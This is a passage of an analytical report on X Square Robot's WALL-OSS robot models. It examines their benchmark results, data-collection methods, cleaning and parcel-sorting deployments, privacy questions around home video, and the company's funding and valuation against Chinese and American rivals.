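The average over all 17 tasks was 51.1. An asterisk marks the five held-out tasks:

| Kind of task | Task progress | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Telling objects apart | Block sorting 100, fruit sorting 96, toys into a basket 58*, pressing a light switch 55, ordering number cards 54 | 72.6 |
| Rigid objects | Ring stacking 86, cup onto a plate 64, table wiping 38*, putting a lid on a pot 30* | 54.5 |
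| Many steps | Flower arranging 51, parcel sorting 48.5 | 49.8 |
| Soft or loose materials | Rope tightening 82*, bean pouring 60*, paper shredding 18, towel folding 10, table setting 9 | 35.8 |
| Precision | Plugging in a charger 9 | 9.0 |

The model is good at working out which object goes where, but much worse at tasks that require dexterity. Picking up the charger earns 2 points, and the robot scored 9 in total over ten trials, so it picked up the charger in at most four of them. The towel score equals what the robot would get for picking up one of the two towels in each trial and doing nothing more.

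The average score was 25.5 after 50,000 training steps. It had doubled by 400,000 steps, when pretraining stopped, and was still rising, so X Square suggests that pretraining may not have reached its limit. But towel folding scored 9 in the first test and 10 in the last, and never exceeded 11.5. Table setting and charger plugging also stayed at 15 or below. The company says this is because movements such as pinching the edge of a cloth have little in common with the rest of the training data. If so, more of the same data won't help much, and the company will need recordings of these skills.

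The held-out tasks used new combinations of objects, and X Square had not recorded those exact tasks on the robot it was testing. The company acknowledges that the public datasets in the training mix may include similar tasks performed by other robots. A good score therefore shows that the model can transfer a skill to a new setting, which is valuable in a home, but not that it can perform a skill that was absent from its training data.

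The model averaged 53.6 on the held-out tasks and 50.0 on the 12 seen tasks. The two groups weren't matched for difficulty, so the gap doesn't show that the model is better at unfamiliar work. Both averages roughly doubled during training, which is more informative. If the model had only been memorising its training tasks, the held-out average should have lagged behind.

### How much ten trials can tell

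If a robot completes eight of ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run success rate runs from about 49% to 94%. A robot that succeeds 75% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one of every 18 ten-trial tests. Partial credit changes the calculation somewhat, but the score on a single task is still a rough estimate. The average over all 170 trials is much less affected by chance.

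Some scores changed a lot between tests of successive versions. Bean pouring went from 12 to 50, fell to 19 and 13, then rose to 50 and 60. Parcel sorting, the task closest to the company's logistics work, dropped from 68.75 to 48.5 in the last 50,000 steps. X Square compares the sudden improvements on some tasks to abilities that appear abruptly in large language models. That may be right for ring stacking, which rose from 18 to 86 with only one late dip. For bean pouring, an unstable model or luck is at least as good an explanation, because the score fell as abruptly as it rose.

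### After training on the task itself

X Square also compared its model with two rivals, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA's DreamZero. It started from each developer's published weights and fine-tuned all three models on the same recordings, about 500 demonstrations for each of 15 tasks. X Square Robot reports these averages for task progress:

| Tasks | WALL-OSS-0.5 | π0.5 | DreamZero |
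|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects (10) | 61.1 | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| Reasoning (5) | 59.3 | 58.9 | 32.7 |
| All 15 | 60.5 | 43.0 | 33.4 |

WALL-OSS-0.5 had the highest score on ten of the 15 tasks. Its lead over π0.5 was largest at putting coloured blocks on matching patches (96 against 42) and sorting items into drawers (52 against 7). It scored lower than π0.5 at placing glasses on a rack (66 against 87) and lower than DreamZero at putting objects into a basket (74.8 against 97.8).

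The overall gap of 17.5 points is too large to be explained by luck in the trials. The reasoning result is a tie, because the two models' totals over 50 trials differ by 2 points out of 500, less than the 3 points given for pressing a single correct button in one of the tasks. The company's WALL-WM paper gives π0.5 an average of 56.4 on what seem to be the same five tasks, so π0.5's score has varied by more than the difference between the two models.

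It's harder to say how much of the lead comes from a better model. X Square chose the tasks, wrote the scoring rules, built the robots and ran the trials. As with WALL-WM, its model also had a head start because it was pretrained on the company's own recordings. Those recordings included ring stacking, so the model had already trained on that task before it got the 500 demonstrations that the rivals had to rely on. Customers who buy X Square's robots still benefit from that earlier training, but a company that wants a model for another robot may not.

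The choice of rivals also makes the result look better. π0.5 dates from April 2025, more than a year before the comparison. The technical report cites its successor, π0.7, which came out in April 2026, but doesn't include it in the comparison. X Square doesn't say whether it had the access to π0.7 it would have needed to test it. Either way, the comparison shows that X Square had overtaken its main American rival's 2025 model on X Square's own robots, but not that it was ahead in May 2026.

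The fine-tuned average of 60.5 looks like a modest improvement on the 51.1 without fine-tuning, but ring stacking is the only task in both sets. (It went from 86 to 91.) Another experiment in the technical report allows a fairer comparison. X Square took ten of the original 17 tasks and fine-tuned the model on all of them together, then did the same with nine more tasks added:

| Task | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on 10 tasks | Fine-tuned on 19 tasks |
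|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel sorting | 48.5 | 50.75 | 82.75 |
| Flower arranging | 51 | 79 | 79 |
| Pressing a light switch | 55 | 53 | 76 |
| Plugging in a charger | 9 | 24 | 35 |
| Table setting | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 50.5 | 60.0 | 64.8 |

Training on the exact task raised the average by only about ten points, and the robot still could not set a table. The jump in parcel sorting came from adding nine other tasks, most of them unrelated to parcels. X Square thinks the extra tasks gave the model more practice at basic movements such as approaching, aligning and grasping. If that is right, work for one customer would improve the robots of all the others, which would help the business. But the evidence is one series of experiments with ten trials per task, and the scores for number cards and cups fell when the nine tasks were added.

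During robot training, WALL-OSS-0.5 lost 15 points on everyday photographs but gained 21.8 points at locating objects in the robot's view and 3.9 at understanding scenes in which a robot is working. The loss would hardly show in these robot tests, which use short, fixed instructions and a few known objects, but it might show in a home.

### WALL-OSS-1.0

On 23 November 2026, X Square introduced a successor, WALL-API-1.0. ifanr's *自变量发布 WALL-API-1.0，主流榜单超越 Astra，扛起具身智能「预训练」的大旗* (2026) reports a success rate of 55.1% in real-robot tests without task-specific training. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), the test consisted of 312 tasks, including some that involved unfamiliar objects, tools or two-armed coordination.

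WALL-OSS-1.0 learns in two stages. The first trains a single network on language, images and movement tokens together, and the second adds the action expert. WALL-OSS-0.5 did all of this in one stage, which X Square had presented as one of its strengths. The two-stage version that did worse in the company's earlier experiments included the action expert from the start, so the change is not a simple reversal. ifanr also reports that WALL-OSS-1.0 computes a movement in less than 60 milliseconds and plans the next one while the robot is still carrying out the current one. WALL-OSS-0.5 needed about 67 milliseconds with full-size images.

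The newer model's 55.1 is a success rate, while the older model's 51.1 measures task progress, so the two scores don't show that six months of work gained four points. A robot that does exactly half of every task has a progress score of 50 and a success rate of zero.

On any set of trials, progress is at least as high as the success rate, because a completed trial earns full marks and a failed one may still earn some. WALL-OSS-1.0 would therefore have scored at least 55.1 for progress on its 312 tasks. The older model's success rate is unpublished, but its scores limit how high it could be. A task with 58 points can include at most five completed trials, and one with 86 points at most eight. Across all 17 tasks, the model could have completed at most 79 of 170 trials (46%), and it probably completed far fewer.

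So the new model's 55.1% is probably a bigger improvement than the four-point difference suggests, provided that the new tasks are not much easier. Nobody outside the company can check how hard they are. The 312 tasks could be mostly sorting and placing, which WALL-OSS-0.5 already did well, or mostly harder tasks involving chargers and towels. Exame doesn't say how many attempts the robot had at each task or what counted as a success. It warns that the figure comes from X Square and is not the chance that a robot will carry out any given instruction in a home or warehouse.

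The larger number of tasks improves the test because a few favourable tasks have less effect on the average. If the robot attempted each task once, 55.1% would correspond to 172 successes, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

A 55% success rate is impressive for tasks the robot hasn't been specifically taught, but it is still far below what a household would accept. If a chore consisted of three such tasks, each with an independent chance of success, the robot would complete the chore about one time in six. X Square still adapts the model to each job for paid work. Exame reports that the company fine-tuned WALL-OSS-1.0 for an unnamed logistics customer, whose parcels the robots turn over to line up the barcodes.

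In a second real-robot test, according to ifanr, WALL-OSS-1.0 without fine-tuning scored 70.8% higher than a fine-tuned π0.5. That is a relative difference, so if π0.5 scored 40, WALL-OSS-1.0 scored about 68. The result is more impressive than any in the May report because WALL-OSS-1.0 had no fine-tuning, but π0.5 was already 19 months old.

### What outsiders have tested

All the real-robot scores so far come from X Square. Outsiders have been able to download WALL-OSS-0.5 since May, and at least one group has examined it closely. The team behind LeRobot, Hugging Face's open software library for robot learning, converted the model to the library's format and found that both versions produced exactly the same outputs. This confirms that the published software is complete and usable, but it doesn't measure how well a robot performs with it, and the team reports no benchmark result.

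RoboChallenge is one of two outside projects that test models on real robots. Developers control its robot arms over the internet, so every model is tested on the same machines. X Square trained WALL-OSS-0.5 partly on RoboChallenge's public recordings, and the model's Hugging Face page, *Wall-OSS-0.5*, lists ready-made settings for four of RoboChallenge's robots. But neither that page nor the technical report gives a RoboChallenge score for the model.

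*RoboArena* (2025) describes the other project, which spreads the testing over many places. Volunteers run two models on their own robots and judge which did better, and the results are used to rank the models. This makes it hard for a developer to tune a model to the test, but the ranking depends on volunteers completing their comparisons. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some volunteers often left assigned comparisons undone, and that RoboArena now marks models with too few completed comparisons. One of the marked models, from X Square's Chinese competitor Spirit, was close to the top of the ranking at the time. X Square mentions no RoboArena rank for WALL-OSS-0.5 in its technical report or funding announcement.

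The company cites the new model's first-place ranking among single models on RoboDojo, reported by ifanr, but RoboDojo tests models in simulation. Simulated tests are easy to repeat thousands of times, which solves the problem of small samples, but they simplify the physics. Grasping a towel or pushing a plug into a socket is especially hard to simulate well, and the real robot did worst on those tasks.

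X Square's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests models in a simulator, with cameras and physics adjusted to match real hardware. Scores in the simulator and on real robots had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a straight line. So a model that does well in the simulator usually does well on a robot, although the two scores may differ. Adding 20 points to every simulator score, for example, wouldn't change the correlation. The benchmark has 44 tasks, according to X Square Robot, and keeps the training scenes separate from the test scenes. The code is public, so other teams can run their own models on the benchmark, but the company chose the tasks.

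WALL-OSS-1.0 has become harder for outsiders to test in one respect, because X Square did not release the main model's code and weights at launch, though it has promised to publish them later. Only test versions of a smaller variant, Lite, were on Hugging Face at launch, and Exame notes that these are not equivalent to the main model. In the meantime, researchers and companies can apply to use the model over the internet through an interface called WALL-API-1.0, which is enough for an independent team to try it on robots and tasks of its own choosing.

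## Collecting data and putting robots to work

WALL-OSS-1.0 succeeded at 55% of unfamiliar tasks in X Square's tests, too few for a robot to be ready to look after a household. The company plans to close the gap by training the model on recordings of people and robots performing tasks. Better robots would then get more work, which would yield more recordings for training. Gulf News' *Series C funding puts X Square Robot among China's highest-valued embodied AI*, an article by the newspaper's branded-content team, describes every cleaned room and delivered item as another lesson for the model.

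A working loop would help justify a high valuation, because recordings are harder to copy than a published model. But each step has to lead to the next, and the evidence is much better for some steps than others.

In an April interview with 赵 (2026), *对话自变量CEO王潜*, technology chief Wang Hao sorted the company's data into four layers. The bottom layer is plain video, followed by recordings from handheld or wearable devices, then recordings from robots. The top layer is interactive data, in which a robot attempts a task and a person helps where it fails. Each layer is harder to collect than the one below, but the easily collected data may be harder to learn from. Chief executive Wang Qian said in the same interview that X Square had run its own data factory since early 2024 and that the factory was among the world's largest.

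### Recording a task without a robot

The usual way to record robot data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through the task. Each operator needs a robot, and people are slow at it because a robot's arms don't move like their own. The Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), which Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced the robot with a handheld gripper carrying a camera. Wang, Pu and colleagues described X Square's version, XRZero-G0, in April 2026.

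The operator wears a virtual-reality headset with a camera, carries a small computer in a backpack and holds a gripper in each hand. The headset's two controllers are attached to the grippers, so the headset can track each gripper's angle, and its position to within about 4 millimetres. One type of gripper closes when the operator presses it, and the other follows the operator's fingers for finer work. Picking up a cup, for example, produces three videos, one from the head and one from each wrist, along with the path of each gripper and a written instruction.

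A robot can't necessarily follow that path. A person reaching for a cup can lean forward or step to one side, while the robot's arms have fixed lengths and joints that bend only so far. Before recording, X Square therefore matches the distance between the operator's grippers to the spacing of the robot's arms. Afterwards, it processes the recordings in four steps:

1. Software discards badly blurred frames and thins out the moments when nothing moves.
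2. A program converts the gripper's path into joint angles for a particular robot. It removes stretches in which a joint would have to bend too far, the arms would collide, or an arm would reach a position from which it can't move in every direction.
3. The company replays a sample of the recordings on a real robot, which repeats the movements without using its cameras. If the robot completes the task, the recording passes.
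4. Long recordings become short steps with descriptions of the objects and actions.

Wang and colleagues report that up to 85% of the data is valid after these checks. According to 金角财经's business column *149元请机器人上门保洁，自变量的野心藏不住了* (2026), only 3% to 20% of the industry's headset recordings are useful. The two figures may measure different things, such as recordings a robot can physically repeat and hours worth training on.

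Recordings of a person's hand don't capture the friction in the robot's joints or the delay in its motors, and none of these steps can add that information. X Square therefore includes some recordings from the robot itself.

### How far the cheaper recordings go

Wang and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of robot-free recordings covering 3,000 tasks. In a separate test, they examined how many robot recordings such data could replace. They compared a baseline of 500 recordings made by teleoperating a robot with a mixture of 500 robot-free recordings and 50 from the robot.

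With the older WALL-OSS model, the mixture matched the baseline at folding a towel (87.5% success for both) and picking bananas (75% for both). On the other three tasks, the paper reports only that the mixture matched or came close to the baseline. In another test, when the researchers kept all 500 robot recordings and added 500 robot-free ones, success at putting a flower into a vase rose from 50% to 75%.

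These results support the first step of the loop, since recordings made without a robot clearly taught the model something useful. They are weaker evidence about the best mix of robot and robot-free recordings. The researchers report no run with the 50 robot recordings alone, so we can't tell how much the model learned from those. The vase test also doubled the total amount of data, and 500 more robot recordings might have helped just as much.

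The robot recordings may have been unnecessary for the easiest work. In a separate test, WALL-OSS grasped a banana 75% of the time after training on 500 robot-free recordings and no robot recordings. If this was the same banana task, adding the 50 robot recordings did not improve the success rate.

The researchers used 2,000 robot-free recordings for a harder task, arranging flowers with two arms, and reached a 70% success rate. The rate fell only to 60% when they set the robot at 45 cm instead of 40, a height new to the model. People wearing the equipment bend and shift as they work, so their recordings show the table from many heights, whereas recordings from a robot on a fixed base always show it from the same height.

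Other developers combine data sources in different proportions. *PRIME W0* (2026) describes a robot model trained on about 10,000 hours of data, 60% from teleoperation, 30% from handheld devices and 10% from simulation. *AIRoA-0* (2026) uses handheld recordings for pretraining and puts the same gripper and camera on the robot, so the recordings need less conversion. X Square is one of several companies and laboratories using this approach, and a competitor would not need its permission to collect similar data.

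### The claim of one twentieth of the cost

In the XRZero-G0 paper, robot-free data costs one twentieth as much to collect as teleoperated data. The paper's summary suggests that the 10-to-1 mixture brings the same saving, but the mixture also contains robot recordings, which still cost the full amount.

Suppose a robot recording costs 100 yuan and a robot-free one costs 5:

| Recordings | Cost (yuan) | Share of baseline |
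|---|---|---|
| 500 from the robot | 50,000 | 100% |
| 50 from the robot and 500 without | 5,000 + 2,500 = 7,500 | 15% |
| The same mixture if robot-free recordings cost nothing | 5,000 | 10% |

By the company's own figures, the mixture is therefore about 6.7 times cheaper than the baseline. Even if the robot-free recordings cost nothing, it would be at most ten times cheaper.

The one-twentieth figure is itself hard to check. Wang and colleagues say it takes account of equipment maintenance, platform development and the constraints on human operators, but they give no breakdown. They do report how long operators took to complete tasks:

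| Task difficulty | Teleoperation | XRZero-G0 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35 seconds | 15 seconds | 2.33 times |
| Medium | 75 seconds | 40 seconds | 1.88 times |
| Hard | 120 seconds | 70 seconds | 1.71 times |

Operators therefore need roughly half as much time per recording. If they earn the same wage with either method, the wage cost falls by only about half, and nearly all the remaining saving has to come from not using a robot. For the total cost to fall to one twentieth, wages could make up at most about 12% of the cost of a teleoperated recording, even on simple tasks. That is possible if the robots are expensive and need a lot of maintenance, but not with a cheap robot arm and a well-paid operator.

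The claim changed again as it spread. The Robot Report (2026) relayed a company statement that the system cuts the need for real-robot data by a factor of up to 20, but the published experiment cut it tenfold, from 500 recordings to 50. 金角财经 repeated the claim that the whole mixture costs a twentieth as much.

Saving 85% would still be very valuable to a company that needs so much data. According to the column, people in the industry think general-purpose robots will need at least tens of millions of hours of good recordings, while the whole industry has a few hundred thousand.

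### Selling the equipment and attracting developers

On 2 July, a few days after the funding announcement, X Square Robot (2026) launched this kind of equipment as a product line, QUANXTA Zero. One version has the familiar headset, grippers and backpack. The flagship replaces the headset and backpack with a headband. A third device, with six cameras, only records first-person video. The company advertises nearly 100 demonstrations an hour, 2.33 times as many as with teleoperation. Wang and colleagues measured the same speed-up on simple tasks, so it is probably smaller on harder ones.

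The package also includes software that assigns recording tasks, removes pauses and failed attempts, labels the rest and sends doubtful cases to a person. X Square can sell the package before its robots can do much work unaided. Unless the company restricts sales, competitors could also buy it and collect data the same way.

The research has since moved towards hands with fingers and learning from fewer examples. X Square Robot lists two such projects on its website. TwinDEX, from September, pairs a wearable three-fingered hand for recording data with a matching hand for the robot. HOST, from August, is meant to let a robot learn a new skill from a single video of a person, without further training. If HOST works well outside the laboratory, having many recordings of each task would be less of an advantage.

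X Square opened a developer platform on 21 September. According to Gasgoo's *X Square Robot Launches "Project Ju Liang 2.0" and Developer Platform* (2026), the platform combines training material, a certification scheme and the company's X2Real simulator benchmark, which comes with nearly 300 hours of data. The company also planned a November contest on real robots with 1 million yuan in prizes. The platform may bring X Square more users and future employees, but practice in a simulator doesn't produce recordings from real homes.

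### Robots beside human cleaners

X Square Robot (2026) launched its home-cleaning service with 58.com, the platform of its investor 58 Group, in Shenzhen on 18 March, and later extended it to Beijing. A customer books through the 58.com app, and a cleaner and a robot arrive together. The robot tidies surfaces, picks up small pieces of rubbish and wipes tables, and the cleaner does everything else.

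*AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, is the best independent account. A three-hour visit cost 149 yuan, about $22, and an X Square engineer helped the robot into the flat. While a human cleaner scrubbed the floor, the robot picked up rubbish and folded clothes, taking several minutes to fold a pair of trousers. The cleaner said the robot had reduced her workload a bit. The customer, who had booked out of curiosity, was pleasantly surprised by the folded trousers.

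金角财经 describes a technology blogger's visit that went worse. The robot got stuck near the front door for ten minutes and often spent a minute or two on a simple movement. It recognised the shoes but not the shoe cabinet, so it left them under it. Then it used the same gripper to fold a pillow cover, which it dropped on the floor.

State media were more positive. People's Daily's *AI-powered cleaning robots team up with humans for home services* reports that a cleaner and a robot finished a 130-square-metre flat in about three hours, a job that usually takes four to five. The robot sorted medicines by their packaging and picked out expired snacks. The article also says the robots don't yet do any cleaning that involves water, and the company keeps them slow for safety.

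The time saved looks smaller once the engineer's hours are included. If one was present, as on the visit AFP describes, the flat took six hours of human work instead of four or five. The engineer is there to support and supervise the robot, so this extra work could disappear as the robots improve. In April, Wang Qian told 赵 that the robots already needed hardly any staff on site. Two months later, *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课* (梁, 2026) still described a cleaner, a robot and an engineer arriving together.

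Remote staff also help the robots, an arrangement Wang compared to Baidu's driverless taxis. When a robot gets stuck, it sends a signal and a person takes control until it can resume. He gave no figure for how often this happens, so a customer watching a robot can't be sure how much of the work it is doing on its own.

Customers seem keen. People's Daily's *Human-robot cleaning service enters over 100 homes in China* reported in May that the eight appointments available each day were booked up for half a month. But the service costs the same as a human cleaner alone, so the bookings don't show what customers would pay for the robot.

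The service is also very small. AFP reported in June that about 200 households had booked it. At 149 yuan each, that comes to about 30,000 yuan ($4,400), from which 58.com and X Square have to pay for the cleaner, the engineer and the robot. Even if all eight daily appointments were filled, the service would bring in only about 435,000 yuan a year. Wang told Liang that his priority for now was to show people a robot that understands tasks and does part of a person's work at home, rather than to prove a revenue model.

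### Is the home the right place to start?

The service makes more sense as research. Christoforos Mavrogiannis, a robotics researcher at the University of Michigan, told AFP that putting a robot out in the world and studying what happens is much more informative than staying in the lab. When a robot fails in a real flat, its developers may discover a problem they had not thought of.

Some competitors agree that homes are the goal but would start elsewhere. In November, the overseas edition of People's Daily quoted Huang Qingqiu, a co-founder of the robot company Moqi, who favours hotels and serviced apartments. Robots there would also make beds and tidy clutter, but the same jobs come up many times a day and a company can collect data more easily. ZENO, another robot maker, is starting with hotels, laundries and care facilities for similar reasons.

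X Square would probably get more repetitions of each task from hotels and more variety from homes. Variety is hard to get in other ways, which favours the company's choice of homes. But a robot that can't yet fold trousers quickly may improve more by folding a thousand pairs in a laundry than one pair in each of 200 flats.

Gasgoo's *OneRobotics, 58.com Reach Deep Cooperation* (2026) reports that 58.com also signed an agreement with OneRobotics in August, covering data sharing and the deployment of robots. If 58.com offers both companies the same access to homes, X Square's partnership with 58.com will not give it data that its rivals can't get.

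### Living with a family

X Square's X Family Member Program, which began in May, leaves robots with families for up to a month. These stays can show how a robot handles a home that changes from day to day, which three-hour visits can't. A robot working five hours a day for 30 days would record as many hours as 50 cleaning visits, and would also encounter the results of its own mistakes, such as a cup it put in the wrong cupboard the day before.

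*X Square Robot recruiting families to trial their humanoid* (Li, 2026) reported that families could apply through the company's website. The form had questions about pets, room sizes and how easy it was to move around the home. X Square did not say how it would choose applicants. If it preferred large, tidy homes without pets, the robots would do better than in an average flat.

Before the programme began, Wang told 赵 that the new robots should in theory be able to do anything within their physical reach, with remote help when needed. He had no target for the number of homes. In August, X Square Robot (2026) confirmed that robots had gone into real households, but it did not say how many, how long they stayed or how often they succeeded.

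In September, the American company Figure reported that its robots completed about 56% of full tasks, such as tidying a living room or making a bed, in 30 homes that were not in their training data, according to the overseas edition of People's Daily. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said in the same article that the result needed independent verification and was well short of commercial reliability. A similar result from X Square's family programme would be more useful than any of its tabletop scores, because the robots would have to work around the clutter, pets and people of a real home.

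### What happens to the video from homes

A cleaning robot has to film the home it works in. According to 梁, the robot stays off unless the customer agrees, and the company removes identifying details from the images and does not share the data with third parties. People's Daily reports that the robot uploads anonymised data to the training platform after each job. X Square's QUANXTA software can blur faces and sensitive backgrounds, add watermarks and limit how long staff have access, but the company describes these features for its recording equipment, not specifically for the cleaning service.

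Blurring faces removes only some of the private information in a recording. A robot that can sort medicines by their packaging also records which ones the family takes. The layout of the rooms, a child's school certificate or a letter on the table could still identify someone. A remote operator who takes over a robot needs a clear view of the room, so anonymising the recording afterwards doesn't protect the family's privacy from the operator.

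Valeria Alessandra Macalupu Chira, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told AFP that people don't know where data from home robots goes or who looks at it. Liu recommends doing as much processing as possible on the robot itself and collecting only what the task requires. The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with X Square's plan to use the recordings for training as well as for cleaning the flat. Customers can at least refuse, but it would help them to know how long the company keeps the recordings and whether it can remove a family's data after training a model on it.

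### Sorting parcels

Parcel sorting is much closer to ordinary industrial work. Parcels come off a lorry in a heap, and someone has to pick them up one at a time, turn each label towards the scanner and put the parcel on the conveyor. X Square's robot arms do this, and also flatten soft packages so the scanner can read them.

In a livestream on 12 August, X Square Robot (2026) reported a rate of 1,816 parcels an hour, or one every 1.98 seconds, with over 98% accuracy. The company says the system handled 10,000 parcels in 5 hours, 14 minutes and 1 second at the World Robot Conference in Beijing later that month, a rate of 1,911 an hour, or one every 1.88 seconds.

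The longer run is better evidence, since a system that jams every hour or two could still do well in a short demonstration. But the company gave no accuracy figure for the longer run. If accuracy was 98%, about 200 of the 10,000 parcels were handled incorrectly.

At the livestream's speed, 98% accuracy allows up to 36 errors an hour. The company did not define an error, so it is unclear how much this matters. A parcel lying label down may just go round again, but one that falls off the line or goes to the wrong city costs far more. If a worker needed a minute to correct each error, 36 errors would take up more than half of the worker's time.

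The number of arms also affects any comparison with human workers. X Square said in its August announcements that the sorting station had several arms, but not how many. Each arm took nearly four seconds per parcel if there were two, or nearly eight if there were four. To compare the station with the people who feed the same line now, a warehouse manager would need its rate per arm, its price and the cost of its errors, as well as the workers' wages and output. A slower robot could still save money by working through the night, when X Square says warehouses find it hard to recruit.

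The company designed this system for one job, with a fast arm instead of a humanoid robot. This improves its chances of selling the system, but makes the result weaker evidence for a general-purpose robot. Makers of ordinary automation also build machines for single jobs, so X Square would have an advantage only if WALL-B, the model that sorts the parcels, can learn the next job with much less engineering.

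X Square says the system is already running on a live sorting line, but a single line could still be the trial Phoenix described, even if it is in daily use.

### Car factories and elder care

These two areas are at an earlier stage, and most public information about them comes from the company. The branded article in Gulf News reports that X Square is working with Jinbei Auto to bring its robots to car production lines. Jinbei is probably the seat and interior maker where Phoenix reported a trial. Neither account gives the number of robots or their speed.

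Gulf News reports that the robots are supposed to deliver items, help with cleaning, talk to residents, patrol and give early warnings at an unnamed high-end elder care provider. The article gives no evidence that robots are already doing this work. In April, Pandaily listed elder care among the company's early sources of revenue, so X Square may already have sold some robots or development work in that sector.

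A mistake in a care home can injure someone, so the robots' current success rates are a bigger obstacle there than in a warehouse. Yang Jianfei of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore told AFP that robots around people still need a supervisor who can press an emergency stop. A care home that has to assign someone to watch the robot saves little labour. Yang also said the industry has no generally accepted safety standards yet.

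### Sales, and whether the work improves the model

In its three August announcements about its robots at work, X Square gave parcel counts and described demonstrations, but did not disclose its revenue, list its customers or say how many robots it had delivered. Outsiders can estimate only the sales from the first 200 cleaning visits, about 30,000 yuan, which X Square has to share with 58.com. Sales to universities, hotels and warehouses may be much larger.

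Much of the demand for robots in China comes from buyers who don't need them to do productive work. Performances, research and data collection accounted for 78.4% of humanoid robots shipped in 2025, according to IDC figures cited by 金角财经. Such sales would bring X Square revenue, but putting a robot in a university laboratory doesn't show that businesses can save money with one, and X Square may never receive the data that robot records.

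The last step of the loop, in which paid work improves the model, has the least evidence. The most specific account comes from Li Ziwen, a manager at 58.com, who told People's Daily that the robot needed more than ten minutes to pick up a towel in its first home test. Li said it could wipe a table by itself a week later and has since learned to fold clothes and clean up after pets.

The robot probably improved, but the account doesn't show that data from homes was the reason. It compares different tasks, and X Square was also changing its models and adding data from other sources during those months. To find out, the company could train one version of a model with the home recordings and one without, then test both in flats that neither was trained on. It has already run similar comparisons for its tokenizer and training method.

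Cleaning has also produced little data so far. Two hundred visits of three hours each would yield at most 600 hours, less than a third of what people wearing headsets recorded for the XRZero-G0 project. Eight visits a day would add 24 hours of recordings. At that rate, reaching the 10 million hours the industry talks about would take more than a thousand years, so the loop can supply that much data only if X Square has many thousands of robots at work.

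Wang Hao says the number of recordings is the wrong measure for homes. He told Zhao that the company looks at how varied, long and complex the tasks are. The robot first tries a task using its current model, and people step in only where it fails, so the new data is concentrated on what the model can't do. An hour of such corrections could well be more useful than many hours of a person picking up cups in a data factory, but outsiders can't tell how much more useful unless X Square publishes the results of training on them.

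## Capital for Chinese robot companies and the route to a listing

X Square raised its Series C during a funding boom for Chinese embodied AI companies. These companies raised 93.5 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) in the first half of 2026, about five times as much as a year earlier, according to Yicai. The number of deals more than doubled to 322, and the average deal was worth about 290 million yuan.

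Only Unitree, AgiBot and Galbot had passed a valuation of 10 billion yuan by the end of 2025. By mid-July 2026, another 19 companies had joined them, and four companies, Galbot, X Square, AI² Robotics and Galaxea AI, had passed 20 billion. The last three had all been below 10 billion at the end of 2025, so their valuations more than doubled in about six months. The market they share is probably part of the reason.

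### Why investors paid more

Yicai attributes investment in Chinese robot companies to progress in large language models, the prospect of stock-market listings and government policy. Language models had improved as developers gave them more data and computing power, and investors hoped the same would work for robots. Much of the money went to companies developing models or collecting data on a large scale.

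Government support made investing in robot companies look safer. President Xi Jinping met leading business founders, including Unitree's Wang Xingxing, in February 2025. In CNA's *China's robotics boom* (2025), observers described such gestures as a hint of where state support would go next. In NDTV's *China Slows Humanoid Robot IPO Rush As Hype Outruns Reality*, a Reuters report from September 2026, Leo Wang, a venture capitalist at Qianchuang Capital, criticised the boom as "campaign-style innovation", in which companies and capital rush into whatever the state favours. Some founders had dozens of interested investors within weeks and refused the usual checks on their business.

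Venture investors need a way to sell their shares, so a startup's valuation depends partly on its chance of listing. Ten robotics companies listed in Hong Kong in the first half of 2026, and 16 more had applied. As an invented example, suppose an investor thinks a startup has an 80% chance of listing in two years at 40 billion yuan and will otherwise be worth 10 billion. The expected value is 34 billion, so an investor who wants a return of 30% a year would accept a valuation of about 20 billion today. If the chance of listing falls to 40% and the startup's robots are just as good, the acceptable valuation drops to about 13 billion.

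### Rivals and their prices

AI² Robotics, which announced its funding on the same day as X Square, is the closest to it in valuation. The Standard's *AI² Robotics prepares for Hong Kong IPO* reports that the company raised nearly 5 billion yuan and is valued at more than 20 billion yuan. The 50 billion yuan valuation that Dotson gave for both companies probably comes from a misreading of the sum AI² raised, because 5 billion is written as 50亿 in Chinese. Dotson's dollar figure for that sum, nearly $735 million, is consistent with 5 billion yuan.

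The new investors in AI² therefore bought at most about a quarter of the company, a share that outsiders can't calculate for X Square.

The American companies have much higher valuations. Skild AI, which develops a model for other companies' robots, announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $1.4 billion at a valuation above $14 billion. Figure, which makes humanoid robots and the models that run them, was valued at $39 billion in September 2025.

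| Company | Valuation | Date | Main product | Known revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X Square Robot | Above 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) | June 2026 | Robot models and robots | None published |
| AI² Robotics | Above 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) | June 2026 | Wheeled humanoids and their model | None published; orders of nearly 500 million yuan |
| Unitree | 61 billion yuan ($9 billion) at its offer price | August 2026 | Humanoid and four-legged robots | 1.70 billion yuan in 2025 |
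| Skild AI | Above $14 billion | January 2026 | Model for other makers' robots | About $30 million in 2025 |
| Figure | $39 billion | September 2025 | Humanoids and their model | None published |

Unitree's offer price valued the company at about 36 times its 2025 revenue, while Skild's investors paid more than 450 times. X Square would need revenue of about 560 million yuan to match Unitree's multiple, but only about 43 million to match Skild's. The revenue needed to justify its valuation therefore depends heavily on the choice of comparison, and both are imperfect. Unitree sells finished machines, while Skild raises money from American investors, who have paid far more for robot companies generally.

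### A model in trials or a robot with sales

凤凰网 argues that 20 billion yuan is a high valuation for a company whose products are mostly in trials. Unitree sold more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Leju, another robot maker, applied to list in Shenzhen with revenue of 258 million yuan. AgiBot has built its 15,000th robot, yet it is aiming for only about twice X Square's valuation. Chan (2026), in *Chinese robot maker AgiBot targets a listing in Hong Kong’s booming market*, reported a target of HK$40 billion to HK$50 billion, or roughly 34 to 43 billion yuan.

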